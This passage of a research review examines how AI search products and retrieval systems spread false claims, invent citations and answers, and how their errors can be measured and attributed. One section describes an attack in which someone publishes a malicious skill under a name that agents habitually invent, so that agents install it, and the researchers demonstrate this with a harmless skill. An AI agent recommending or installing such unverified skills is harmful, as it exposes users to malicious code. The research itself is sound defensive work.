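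The rates below also draw on two monthly audits of 11 chatbots. Talbot and Olson (2025) reported the June 2025 audit in *AI False Claims Monitor*, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported the July audit. For the two August audits, the last column is the remainder.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
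| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between the two August audits, false and correct answers both became more common because the chatbots stopped declining to answer. But among the replies that gave an answer, the share repeating the falsehood also rose, from 26% to 35%, so the drop in refusals doesn't fully explain the increase in false answers.

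Search may not have caused the rise. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that between the audits, developers gave the chatbots web access and also made them less likely to decline to answer. Perplexity was a search product from the start, yet The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them in August 2025. The choice of claims probably also matters a great deal, since the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, nearly as much as over the whole year.

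The rate has since fallen slightly, to just over 28% for 11 chatbots in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The latest edition, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), covers the same chatbots, but NewsGuard releases the results only to readers who request the report.

A newer experiment by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), compares chatbots with ordinary search engines, which is the choice many users face. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had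 in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the premise.

The chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse than the results themselves, and Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to debunk the stories. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" replies contained useful context. The models were not tested without search, but many of the stories were probably too recent for them to have learned about in training, in which case the best they could do without search is abstain.

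The failures seem to depend on which pages are available. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in the replies that failed than in those that didn't. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are more often inaccurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In one NPR test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI warned that it could find no official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph of its reply.

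### Searches that confirm the wrong thing

A model can also go wrong when the pages it finds are all accurate but answer a different question. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied recommendations of *skills*, small files of instructions that teach an AI agent to do a particular task. Developers publish skills in open registries, one of which lists more than 1.7 million, and users often ask an agent which skill to install.

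Yuan and colleagues sent 15,000 requests to 12 models and agents. They took 5,000 from questions on developer forums and wrote the other 10,000 from descriptions of real skills, so that a correct answer existed. All but one of the systems could search the web. For the forum questions, Yuan and colleagues told the systems to search when unsure and to leave the list of names empty if they could not verify a skill. They counted a name as invented only if they could not find it in the registries or on the code-sharing site GitHub.

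With search on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended 6,039 different names, of which 2,982 (49.4%) did not exist. The 49.4% is a share of distinct names, not of replies, and the model recommended nothing for 26.6% of the requests. For the other systems, the share of names that did not exist ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini to 62.0% for an agent using a small open-weight model.

Most of the invented names were sensible descriptions, such as "file-system-operations", or the names of familiar programs, such as "visual-studio-code". A web search for either returns plenty of results because file operations and Visual Studio Code are real, but those results don't show that anyone has published a skill under that name.

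Yuan and colleagues did not run Sonnet 4.6 without search, so its 49.4% rate does not show that search made it worse. Claude Opus 4.7 ran without search and had a lower rate, 36.7%, but its training data were recent enough to include real skills. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a general web search did not prevent the errors, even though the model was told to check.

A check that fails to catch an invented name can still do harm if it makes the name look verified. Sonnet 4.6 repeated its most common invention in an average of 7.8 out of 10 runs of the same request, so an attacker could learn the name, publish a malicious skill under it and wait for an agent to install it. Yuan and colleagues demonstrated this by publishing a harmless skill called "classification-model-builder", a name that the coding agent Claude Code tended to invent. The agent recommended the skill,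 then found and installed it when they told it to. After publication, even a correctly targeted search would confirm that the skill exists.

Searching the right collection worked much better. Yuan and colleagues gave four open-weight models the ten closest names from an index of real skills and told them to choose only from that list. The average share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. The models were still not very useful, because even the best-protected system named the correct skill only about one time in six.

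### Getting models to abstain when search fails

These error rates can all change, and *e*₀ in particular varies widely between models. If the model in the example had GPT-4o's *e*₀ of 15.4% instead of 60%, its error rate with search would be about 8%, well below the 20% from memory.

In a small trial by Joren and colleagues, training a model to say "I don't know", the obvious way to lower *e*₀, led it to give more wrong answers. They trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with documents, replacing the answers to 400 of them with "I don't know". On Musique, the model abstained on 11.8% of questions before training and got 59.4% wrong. Afterwards it abstained on about 2% or less and got about 75% wrong, whether the 400 questions were chosen at random or because their context was insufficient. A version trained only on real answers never abstained, so the "I don't know" examples had some effect,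 but far too little. The training was unstable and the model small, so a large developer might well do better.

Gemini 4 Argon abstained on many AA-Omniscience questions, which shows that developers can make a model much more restrained, at least when it answers from memory. But Gemini 1.5 Pro was even more restrained on FreshQA without documents, and it lost most of that restraint once it had them. We shouldn't assume that Argon's caution carries over without testing it on documents that don't contain enough information to answer the question.

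Better evidence supports abstention rules applied from outside the model. The simplest rule, declining whenever the context is insufficient, would discard many right answers, because leading models correctly answer 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context from memory, by inference or by luck. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model to predict whether an answer was wrong, using the language model's estimate of its own confidence and a label for whether the context was sufficient. The system withheld an answer when the predicted risk exceeded a threshold that the operator could set.

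The system used the model's confidence and a label for whether the retrieved text was sufficient to decide which questions to answer. Among the questions it still answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The gain was largest on HotpotQA. On Musique, where Gemma got only 18.4% of questions right, adding the sufficiency label was no better than using the confidence estimate alone. A stricter threshold makes the remaining answers more reliable, but users get fewer of them.

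Wu and colleagues tested a rule for handling false documents. The model answers with and without the document, and the system gives the answer with the higher probability, after adjusting for the different spread of the two sets of probabilities. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% and cut errors from following a false document by about two-thirds. But GPT-4o also ignored a correct document more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%. The rule also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

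Asking a model to check its own output is less reliable. When Yuan and colleagues told the four open-weight models to remove any skill name they could not verify, the average share of invented names fell only from 40.8% to 33.2%, mainly because the models recommended fewer skills. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on finding errors they had inserted into factual texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 84% accurate at telling whether a text contained an error, but most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. Web search and extra training each helped only partly, and the training's benefit did not carry over reliably to new kinds of data.

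Developers can also raise *s* by having the system search again before it answers. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a system that keeps searching until it has sufficient context. If an employee asks for the specifications of the server used in a project, the first search may return only the server's ID number, which the system then looks up in another database. Repeated searching helps only if the answer exists somewhere the system can reach. For a propaganda story that no one has yet debunked, it may only return more copies of the false claim.

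## What do tests of finished products find?

Most of the experiments on insufficient and false documents used systems that researchers assembled themselves. In an audit of a finished product, outsiders question the version its users see, save the answers with their links, and grade both. The audits published in 2026 suggest that current products answer most simple factual questions correctly, but the links beside an answer often lead to pages that don't support it.

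### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries Google places above its search results. The newest audit of them, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,611 health questions that the team sent to Google between September 16 and 18, 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set in which physicians wrote a marking scheme for each question. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

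Agnoli and colleagues graded support and accuracy separately. For support, an open classifier called HallOumi compared each cited statement with the pages linked to it, and classified 47.1% of 12,175 statements as supported. When people checked 100 statements, they disagreed with HallOumi on 19, and in 16 of those they found support it had missed. Correcting for this strictness raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after the child had bumped their head. None of the cited pages contained that advice.

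GPT-4.1 graded the overviews' accuracy using the physicians' marking schemes. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, so these scores are not error rates. It is more worrying that 22.2% of the 2,065 overviews for which physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid made at least one such claim.

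Accuracy was almost unrelated to support (a correlation of 0.01), and overviews without links scored about as well as those with links. Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The web pages may be out of date, Gemini may answer mainly from its weights, or the system may write the answer and then look for matching links. Telling these apart would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval. The questions averaged 44 words, longer than typical searches, but the main results held for the shorter ones.

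Two audits from earlier in 2026 found that cited pages supported the answers better. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days, about half of them on sports, and collected 7,583 overviews. A Grok model split the overviews into 98,020 claims, checked them against the cited pages and found 11.0% unsupported. Most of the unsupported claims did not appear in the pages, while 2.7% of all claims contradicted the pages. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and overturned two.

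The AI company Oumi ran the other audit for the *New York Times*, using questions from SimpleQA. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91% of 1,609 overviews contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported.

| Audit | Questions | Text used to check each statement | Statements supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Pages linked to that statement | 56.7% (corrected) |
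| Webb | SimpleQA | Passages that Google's links pointed to | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Every readable page the overview cited | 89.0% |

Agnoli and colleagues attribute their lower figure partly to harder questions and a different grader. The choice of pages used to check each claim probably matters too. Under Xu and colleagues' method, a claim passes if any page cited in the overview supports it. A reader who clicks the link beside a sentence applies a stricter test, because they check the sentence against that page alone.

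Google told reporters that the Oumi study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder. Webb reports Google's objections that SimpleQA does not resemble real searches and that some of its reference answers are wrong. He replies that Gemini models score within about three points of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version. This comparison addresses the wrong answers but leaves open whether the questions are realistic. Oumi also sells the technology that did the grading, and it had to assume that Gemini was given only the linked passages. If Gemini was given more, some "unsupported" claims had a source that Google did not show.

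Oumi could compare Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 on only 158 questions. The share of overviews that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. This small sample suggests that a model upgrade can make a product more accurate but harder to check.

None of these figures applies to Google's Gemini chatbot. The British consumer organization Which? found that the chatbot and AI Overviews performed differently on the same questions. The NPR and NewsGuard propaganda test also found a difference, with chatbots doing better than AI summaries.

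### Citation recall and citation precision

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people grade how well citations supported the answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The graders were crowd workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. *Citation recall* is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

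Suppose a product gives this four-sentence answer about Claude Shannon:

| Sentence | Links | Links that support the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon was born on April 30, 1916. | 2 | 2 |
| He grew up in Gaylord, Michigan. | 2 | 1 |
| He published his theory of communication in 1948. | 1 | 0 |
| He died in 2001. | 0 | 0 |

The citations fully support the first two of the four sentences, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five links support their sentence, so citation precision is 60%. All four sentences are true, so a test of truthfulness alone would score the answer at 100%.

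A developer can raise precision without helping the reader. Deleting the bad link from the third sentence would raise precision to 75% and leave recall at 50%. An answer with one good link and three unlinked sentences would have 100% precision and 25% recall.

The 2023 results show why both precision and recall are necessary. Bing Chat had higher precision than NeevaAI (89.5% to 72.0%) but lower recall (58.7% to 67.6%). On average across the four products, about a quarter of citations did not support their statement.

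Agnoli and colleagues' 56.7% is a kind of recall, but it covers only statements that had a link. The overviews also contained 4,996 factual statements without a link. Counting those as unsupported lowers the figure to about 40%, which is closer to what Liu and colleagues measured.

### Medical answers and deep-research reports

SourceCheckup, an earlier automated test, checked whether the sources that language models cite for medical statements support those statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that valid links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even for models with retrieval.

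Later papers quote its results in ways that seem to conflict. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, write that 30% to 50% of individual medical statements may lack adequate support. Xu and colleagues give 50% to 90% for what appears to be the same study. The higher range probably counts whole answers that contain at least one unsupported statement. If 30% of statements lack support and the failures are independent, an answer with five statements has an 83% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement.

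Testing whether a source supports a sentence also doesn't show whether the source is adequate for the user's situation, which *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats as a separate matter. A page can support a sentence about a drug and still be too old, or concern a different group of patients. Such a test also misses omitted advice, because an overview can leave out a warning and still have perfect citation recall. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy and found medical safeguards in only 11% of the overviews.

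Test results vary widely for deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes two tests of 100 tasks each. The first used PhD-level research tasks, and citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The second used tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, and the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

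*DeepTRACE* (2025) reports lower figures, with citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. For Perplexity's deep-research mode, 97.5% of statements lacked support from the system's own sources. The products, tasks and definitions differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the agents. *DeepTRACE* also found that some products list many sources they never cite in the text, which makes a report look better researched than it is. Precision and recall don't measure this fault.

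### News answers

In the largest of the 2026 news tests, Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over 14 days in February. A Gemini model wrote the questions from each day's BBC reporting in six languages. With web search on, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. Average accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower in a one-day comparison without answer options, so the multiple-choice scores are an upper bound. The team describes the chatbots as production systems but lists API identifiers for them, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

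Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79.3%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes one of the errors, in which a chatbot used the wrong source for the question. BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but the chatbot answered 10%, faithfully reporting an English-language industry site that gave 10% to 12%.

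Small mistakes in the question reduced accuracy more. Suzgun and colleagues took a set of questions about US and Canadian news and changed one fact in each, as a user with a faulty memory might. The accuracy of the four leading models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is mainly concerned with outdated information. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated rules or figures as current, or gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. With so few questions, the results are weak evidence of how common these errors are in ordinary use.

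The broadest audit by journalists is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

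These figures imply that more than half of the faulty answers (25 of the 45 percentage points) had no major accuracy problem, so a grader who checked only the facts would have passed them. Sourcing also explains most of the difference between products. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

The broadcasters who graded the answers have a stake in how AI companies credit their work. The EBU and BBC warn against comparing the results directly with the BBC's smaller first study, although they see some improvement since then. The broadcasters do not appear to have repeated the test in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures.

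The BBC's first study found faults that a closed-book test could not have found, because such a test gives the model no articles to misquote, credit to the wrong publisher or read after they have gone out of date. According to the technology news site DIGIT, Perplexity misquoted a statement by the family of the singer Liam Payne, and Copilot relied on out-of-date articles about Scottish independence. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC also lists invented links and the misattribution of syndicated stories, which one outlet writes and others republish.

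Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested only attribution in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. It gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The sample was ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries (Search Engine Land, *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*, 2025). The tools were wrong more than 60% of the time and rarely admitted uncertainty (Fortune, 2025). Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3 (eWeek).

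This is a demanding test of one skill, identifying an article from an excerpt. The 60% shows how badly these tools did that in March 2025. It is not an error rate for news answers, because most people ask about an event rather than paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from.

### Legal research tools

Legal research tools are a good test of what a specialized product adds, because their makers control the document collection. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three such tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They registered the questions publicly before the test so they could not select only those that made the tools look bad. The set included bar exam questions, differences between jurisdictions, simple facts about cases and questions with a false premise.

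People with legal expertise graded every answer. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. Another grader, using only the written criteria, agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of 48 responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
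|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI on the overall hallucination rate only because it often failed to give a complete answer. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

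Magesh and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the same questions without search. All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 overall, but when the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their responses were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison may favor the legal tools, because the prompt told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, so it probably gave some wrong answers without qualifications it would otherwise have included.

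Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the Missouri Supreme Court decision that had struck it down. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

### The dispute over what counts as a hallucination

LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. After the test, it released a second version of its tool and stated that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". On this reading, the company promises only that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would also meet that standard. In one exchange, Lexis+ AI credited a real case to a nonexistent judge, Luther A. Wilgarten.

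Thomson Reuters executives used the word "hallucination" differently. One seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another meant any response that sounds plausible but is completely false. The company turned down three requests from Magesh and colleagues for access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, and granted it only after they had released their first results. Its other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, searches only a library of articles by the company's own lawyers, which explains many of its incomplete answers. Magesh and colleagues point out that Thomson Reuters nonetheless marketed that library for general legal research.

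The broader definition is more useful to a lawyer, who needs to know what a case decided, not just that it exists. It also depends more on the grader's judgment. For example, an overruled case counts as a failed citation, even though it might be a useful starting point.

The test questions may have been harder than lawyers' everyday ones, and Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in practice. Only the vendors know what lawyers actually ask. The test was meant to check the claim that retrieval had solved the problem. A rate of 17 percent is enough to refute that claim for the products on sale in spring 2024, but it is weak evidence about their successors.

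### Why audits rarely identify the faulty component

An auditor usually sees only the question, the answer and the links. The legal tools also list the documents they retrieved, but not which passages reached the model. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about a bankruptcy deadline, it cited a case about deadlines in tax court. The researchers could not tell whether the passage supplied to the model lacked the key information or the model had failed to use it.

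The tools also changed during the study, and Magesh and colleagues could not tell whether the vendor had altered its own software or the underlying model had changed. This makes an audit hard to repeat and interpret.

Suzgun and colleagues tried to infer the causes of 1,497 wrong answers from the outside by having three language models sort them into eight types of error. The models attributed most of the errors to retrieval, but all three chose the same type for only 54.5%.

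## When a sourced answer is wrong, which component is at fault?

An outside auditor has to guess at causes, but a developer can log the queries a product sent, the pages that came back and the text that reached the model. Even with complete logs, the developer needs a rule for deciding which error to blame, because several may have contributed to one false sentence.

### Six stages and two rules

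The table uses the question of when Claude Shannon was born to show where a sourced answer can fail.

| Stage | Example of a failure | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | The model takes it to be about a different Shannon | Language model |
| Writing the query | The model searches for "shannon information theory" and leaves out the birth date | Language model |
| Retrieval | The search engine returns no page with the date | Retriever |
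| Ranking | A page with the date comes eighth, and only the first five reach the model | Retriever |
| Reading the pages | The model mistakes the date of death for the date of birth | Language model |
| Writing the answer | The model finds 1916 on the page but writes 1961 | Language model |

In a typical search product, the language model carries out four of the six stages, including the two before retrieval, so a search can fail because of the model rather than the retriever.

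*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into 16 types under four stages: chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation. Chunking means cutting documents into passages before anyone asks a question. In one example, a user asks why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The retriever misses the passage with the answer because it refers only to "the country", and the name is in the passage before it. This is classified as a chunking error, although it first showed up in retrieval. The classification has no separate stage for query writing and leaves out errors in the documents themselves.

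The team labeled 377 wrong answers by hand, assigning each to the earliest stage that had gone wrong. They also built an automatic tool that works backwards. If the passages that reached the generator held enough of the evidence, the tool assigns the error to the generator. Otherwise, if the reranker dropped passages that the retriever had found, it assigns the error to the reranker. If neither applies, it looks for the question's key concepts in the passages that hold the answer, and assigns the error to chunking if they are missing. It assigns all remaining errors to the retriever.

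The tool and the people identified the same stage as the source of the error for only 57.8% of the answers. People attributed 161 errors to retrieval and 93 to generation, while the tool attributed 127 to retrieval and 122 to generation. A developer who trusted the tool would spend too much effort on the generator.

*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for systems that search several times before answering. The first check is whether the answer was right but in the wrong format. If the answer was wrong, the second check is whether the retrieved pages contained enough evidence. If they did, the model's reasoning is at fault. If they didn't, the third check is whether the query was valid, meaning that it named the correct people or things, sought relevant information and was specific enough. The retriever is at fault only if a valid query failed to return the evidence.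 If the query contained an invented name or an unsupported assumption, the fault lies in the reasoning that produced it.

A rule that separates a bad search engine from a bad request is better for search products, but it is hard to apply. Jiao and colleagues trained small models to make the diagnosis, and these agreed with a larger model's labels 81.3% of the time, but only 62.0% of the time on badly written queries. No person supplied the labels, so these figures measure how well the small models imitate the larger one rather than how often they are correct. The repairs provide some indirect support for the diagnoses. The system fixed 22.1% of wrong answers when the small and larger models agreed on the diagnosis and 10.5% when they did not, although cases that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix.

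### Scoring each component separately

Diagnostic metrics score the retriever and the generator separately. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first uses a language model to split the system's answer and a reference answer into claims. The model then checks each claim against the other answer and every retrieved passage.

The retriever's main score is *claim recall*, the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the retrieved passages. The generator's counterpart is *context utilization*, the share of those retrieved claims that the generator included in its answer. When GPT-4 was paired with BM25, an older retriever that matches words, claim recall was 74.0%, context utilization was 61.4%, and the answers contained 49.7% of the reference claims.

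These numbers give a rough idea of which component to improve. A perfect retriever would raise the 49.7% to about 61% if GPT-4 kept using the same share of the retrieved claims. That assumption is reasonable, because GPT-4's utilization hardly changed (60.4%) when Ru and colleagues gave it a stronger retriever. A generator that used every retrieved claim would raise the 49.7% to about 74%.

RAGChecker also divides an answer's wrong claims by where they came from:

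| Source of the wrong claim | GPT-4 with BM25 | GPT-4 with the stronger retriever |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant passage | 26.2% | 28.9% |
| An irrelevant passage | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| No retrieved passage | 8.7% | 5.7% |
| All wrong claims, as a share of all claims | 39.0% | 38.0% |

With better retrieval, GPT-4 made up fewer claims but copied more wrong ones from otherwise useful passages, so the total for wrong claims fell by only one point. The totals are high partly because RAGChecker counts any claim missing from the reference answer as wrong, even though some of these claims were probably true.

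### Replacing one component at a time

Metrics describe a run that has already happened, so a tester who wants to know what a better component would have changed has to replace one. In the simplest version, the tester records the system's errors, replaces the retrieved pages with pages known to contain the answer, and runs the same generator again. The generator is responsible for any errors that remain, while those that disappear arose before the reading stage. The tester can also change only the retriever or only the model.

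Such tests are unreliable on the live web because search results change between runs. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a fixed collection of 100,195 documents and 830 difficult questions. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours verifying which documents supported each answer. The team then paired models with BM25, which matches words, and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer retriever that compares meanings. They also gave two models all the supporting documents directly.

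| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Accuracy with all supporting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| gpt-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

With the better retriever, gpt-4.1 failed on 64.6% of the questions. When it was given the supporting documents, it failed on 6.5%, so nine-tenths of its errors disappeared. The retriever did not cause all of those errors, because gpt-5 got twice as many questions right using the same retriever and searching the same documents. It searched about 22 times per question, compared with 9 for gpt-4.1, and found 79% of the supporting documents instead of 37%. With better or more persistent queries, gpt-4.1 would have found much of the evidence it lacked.

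Supplying the documents by hand skips query writing, retrieval and ranking all at once, and removes the distracting documents that a real search would return. The result shows that gpt-4.1 rarely failed at reading good evidence, but not which earlier stage was at fault.

Some errors come from settings that belong to neither the model nor the retriever. To save money, Chen and colleagues gave the models only the first 512 tokens of each retrieved document. When they let gpt-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% with the same retriever. Other designs have no separate retriever to replace. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes an agent that searches the BrowseComp-Plus documents with ordinary terminal commands and no search index.

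Some researchers look inside the generator to explain errors that remain when the evidence is present. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traced how strongly the question and the retrieved text influenced each answer as the signal passed through the layers of a small Llama model. It compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers on each of three test sets. In right answers, the influence took longer paths and came from more of the text, while in wrong answers it was concentrated at a few points. Missing evidence may explain part of this difference, because the comparison did not separate wrong answers that had the evidence from those that lacked it. When the passages mixed useful and distracting material, the wrong answers tended to follow text that resembled the question only on the surface.

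### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Substitution measures the gain from replacing each component, but these gains rarely sum to the gain from replacing both. Suppose a system with a weak retriever and a weak generator is 50% accurate. A strong retriever alone raises accuracy to 65%, a strong generator alone raises it to 60%, and both together raise it to 85%. The separate gains total 25 points, but the joint gain is 35, so 10 points appear only when both components are replaced.

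The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the total by averaging over every order in which someone could install the strong components:

| Order | Retriever's gain | Generator's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever first | 65 − 50 = 15 | 85 − 65 = 20 |
| Generator first | 85 − 60 = 25 | 60 − 50 = 10 |
| Average | 20 | 15 |

The retriever gets 20 points of credit and the generator gets 15. In general, let *v*(*S*) be the accuracy when the components in the set *S* are strong and the rest are weak. The Shapley value of component *i* is the average of *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) over all installation orders, where *S* contains the components installed before *i*. Six components can be installed in 720 orders, but there are only 64 combinations of weak and strong versions to test.

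The method's main attraction is that the two shares add up to the full 35 points, because each component gets half of the 10 joint points. This equal split is a convention. No experiment could show that five points belong to each component, because neither produces any of the joint points without the other. Other conventions can reverse the ranking. For example, giving all the joint points to the generator would credit it with 20 and the retriever with 15.

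The average is also the wrong number for many decisions. A company that already has the strong retriever would gain 20 points by upgrading its generator, whatever the Shapley value is. Each component also gets half the credit whether a right answer requires both to be strong or either one would be enough, but the developer has to fix both components in the first case and only one in the second.

In the BrowseComp-Plus results, going from gpt-4.1 with BM25 to gpt-5 with the better retriever raised accuracy by 55.5 points. The Shapley method attributes 38.0 of those points to the model and 17.5 to the retriever. The model's share includes gains from better searching as well as better reading. The two upgrades together added less than the sum of their separate gains, since the better retriever added 20.8 points for gpt-4.1 but only 14.2 for gpt-5, probably because gpt-5 made up for poor search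 results by searching more.

Even that finding depends on the scale. Measured by the share of errors removed, the better retriever helped gpt-5 more: it cut gpt-5's errors by 32% and gpt-4.1's by 24%. A report that credits a percentage of an improvement to retrieval should therefore state the starting point, the scale and the rule for dividing joint gains.

### How errors on fresh news divide

Developers can run these experiments on their own systems, but testers of commercial chatbots mostly have to classify errors afterwards. The table groups the wrong answers in the BBC news test by Suzgun and colleagues. Three models classified each wrong answer. At least two gave the same category for 90.6% of them, and a fixed order of priority decided the rest.

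| What went wrong | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| The search found a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| The information was right, but the test could not score the reply's format | 137 | 9.2% |
| The model put its own reasoning or beliefs above the evidence | 123 | 8.2% |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organization | 67 | 4.5% |
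| The model misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% |
| The model confused timeframes or used outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| The model dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

The first two rows make up 71.5% of the errors, and Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is retrieval rather than reasoning. The second row includes the Hindi question about merchant mariners and a reply that gives a country's crude oil imports when the question was about its total imports. In both cases the answer matches its source, but the source is about something slightly different from the question.

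The table has no row for a badly written query. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that writing queries and choosing sources are partly the model's work, so their categories do not cleanly separate search errors from model errors. Under Jiao and colleagues' rule, someone would have to check the queries behind all 1,071 answers in the first two rows before blaming the retriever. The 71.5% is best read as the share of errors that arose before the model had the right text.

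The breakdown of errors also varies by model. Gemini 3 Pro relied on its own reasoning over the evidence in 21.2% of its errors, compared with 6% to 10% for the other models.

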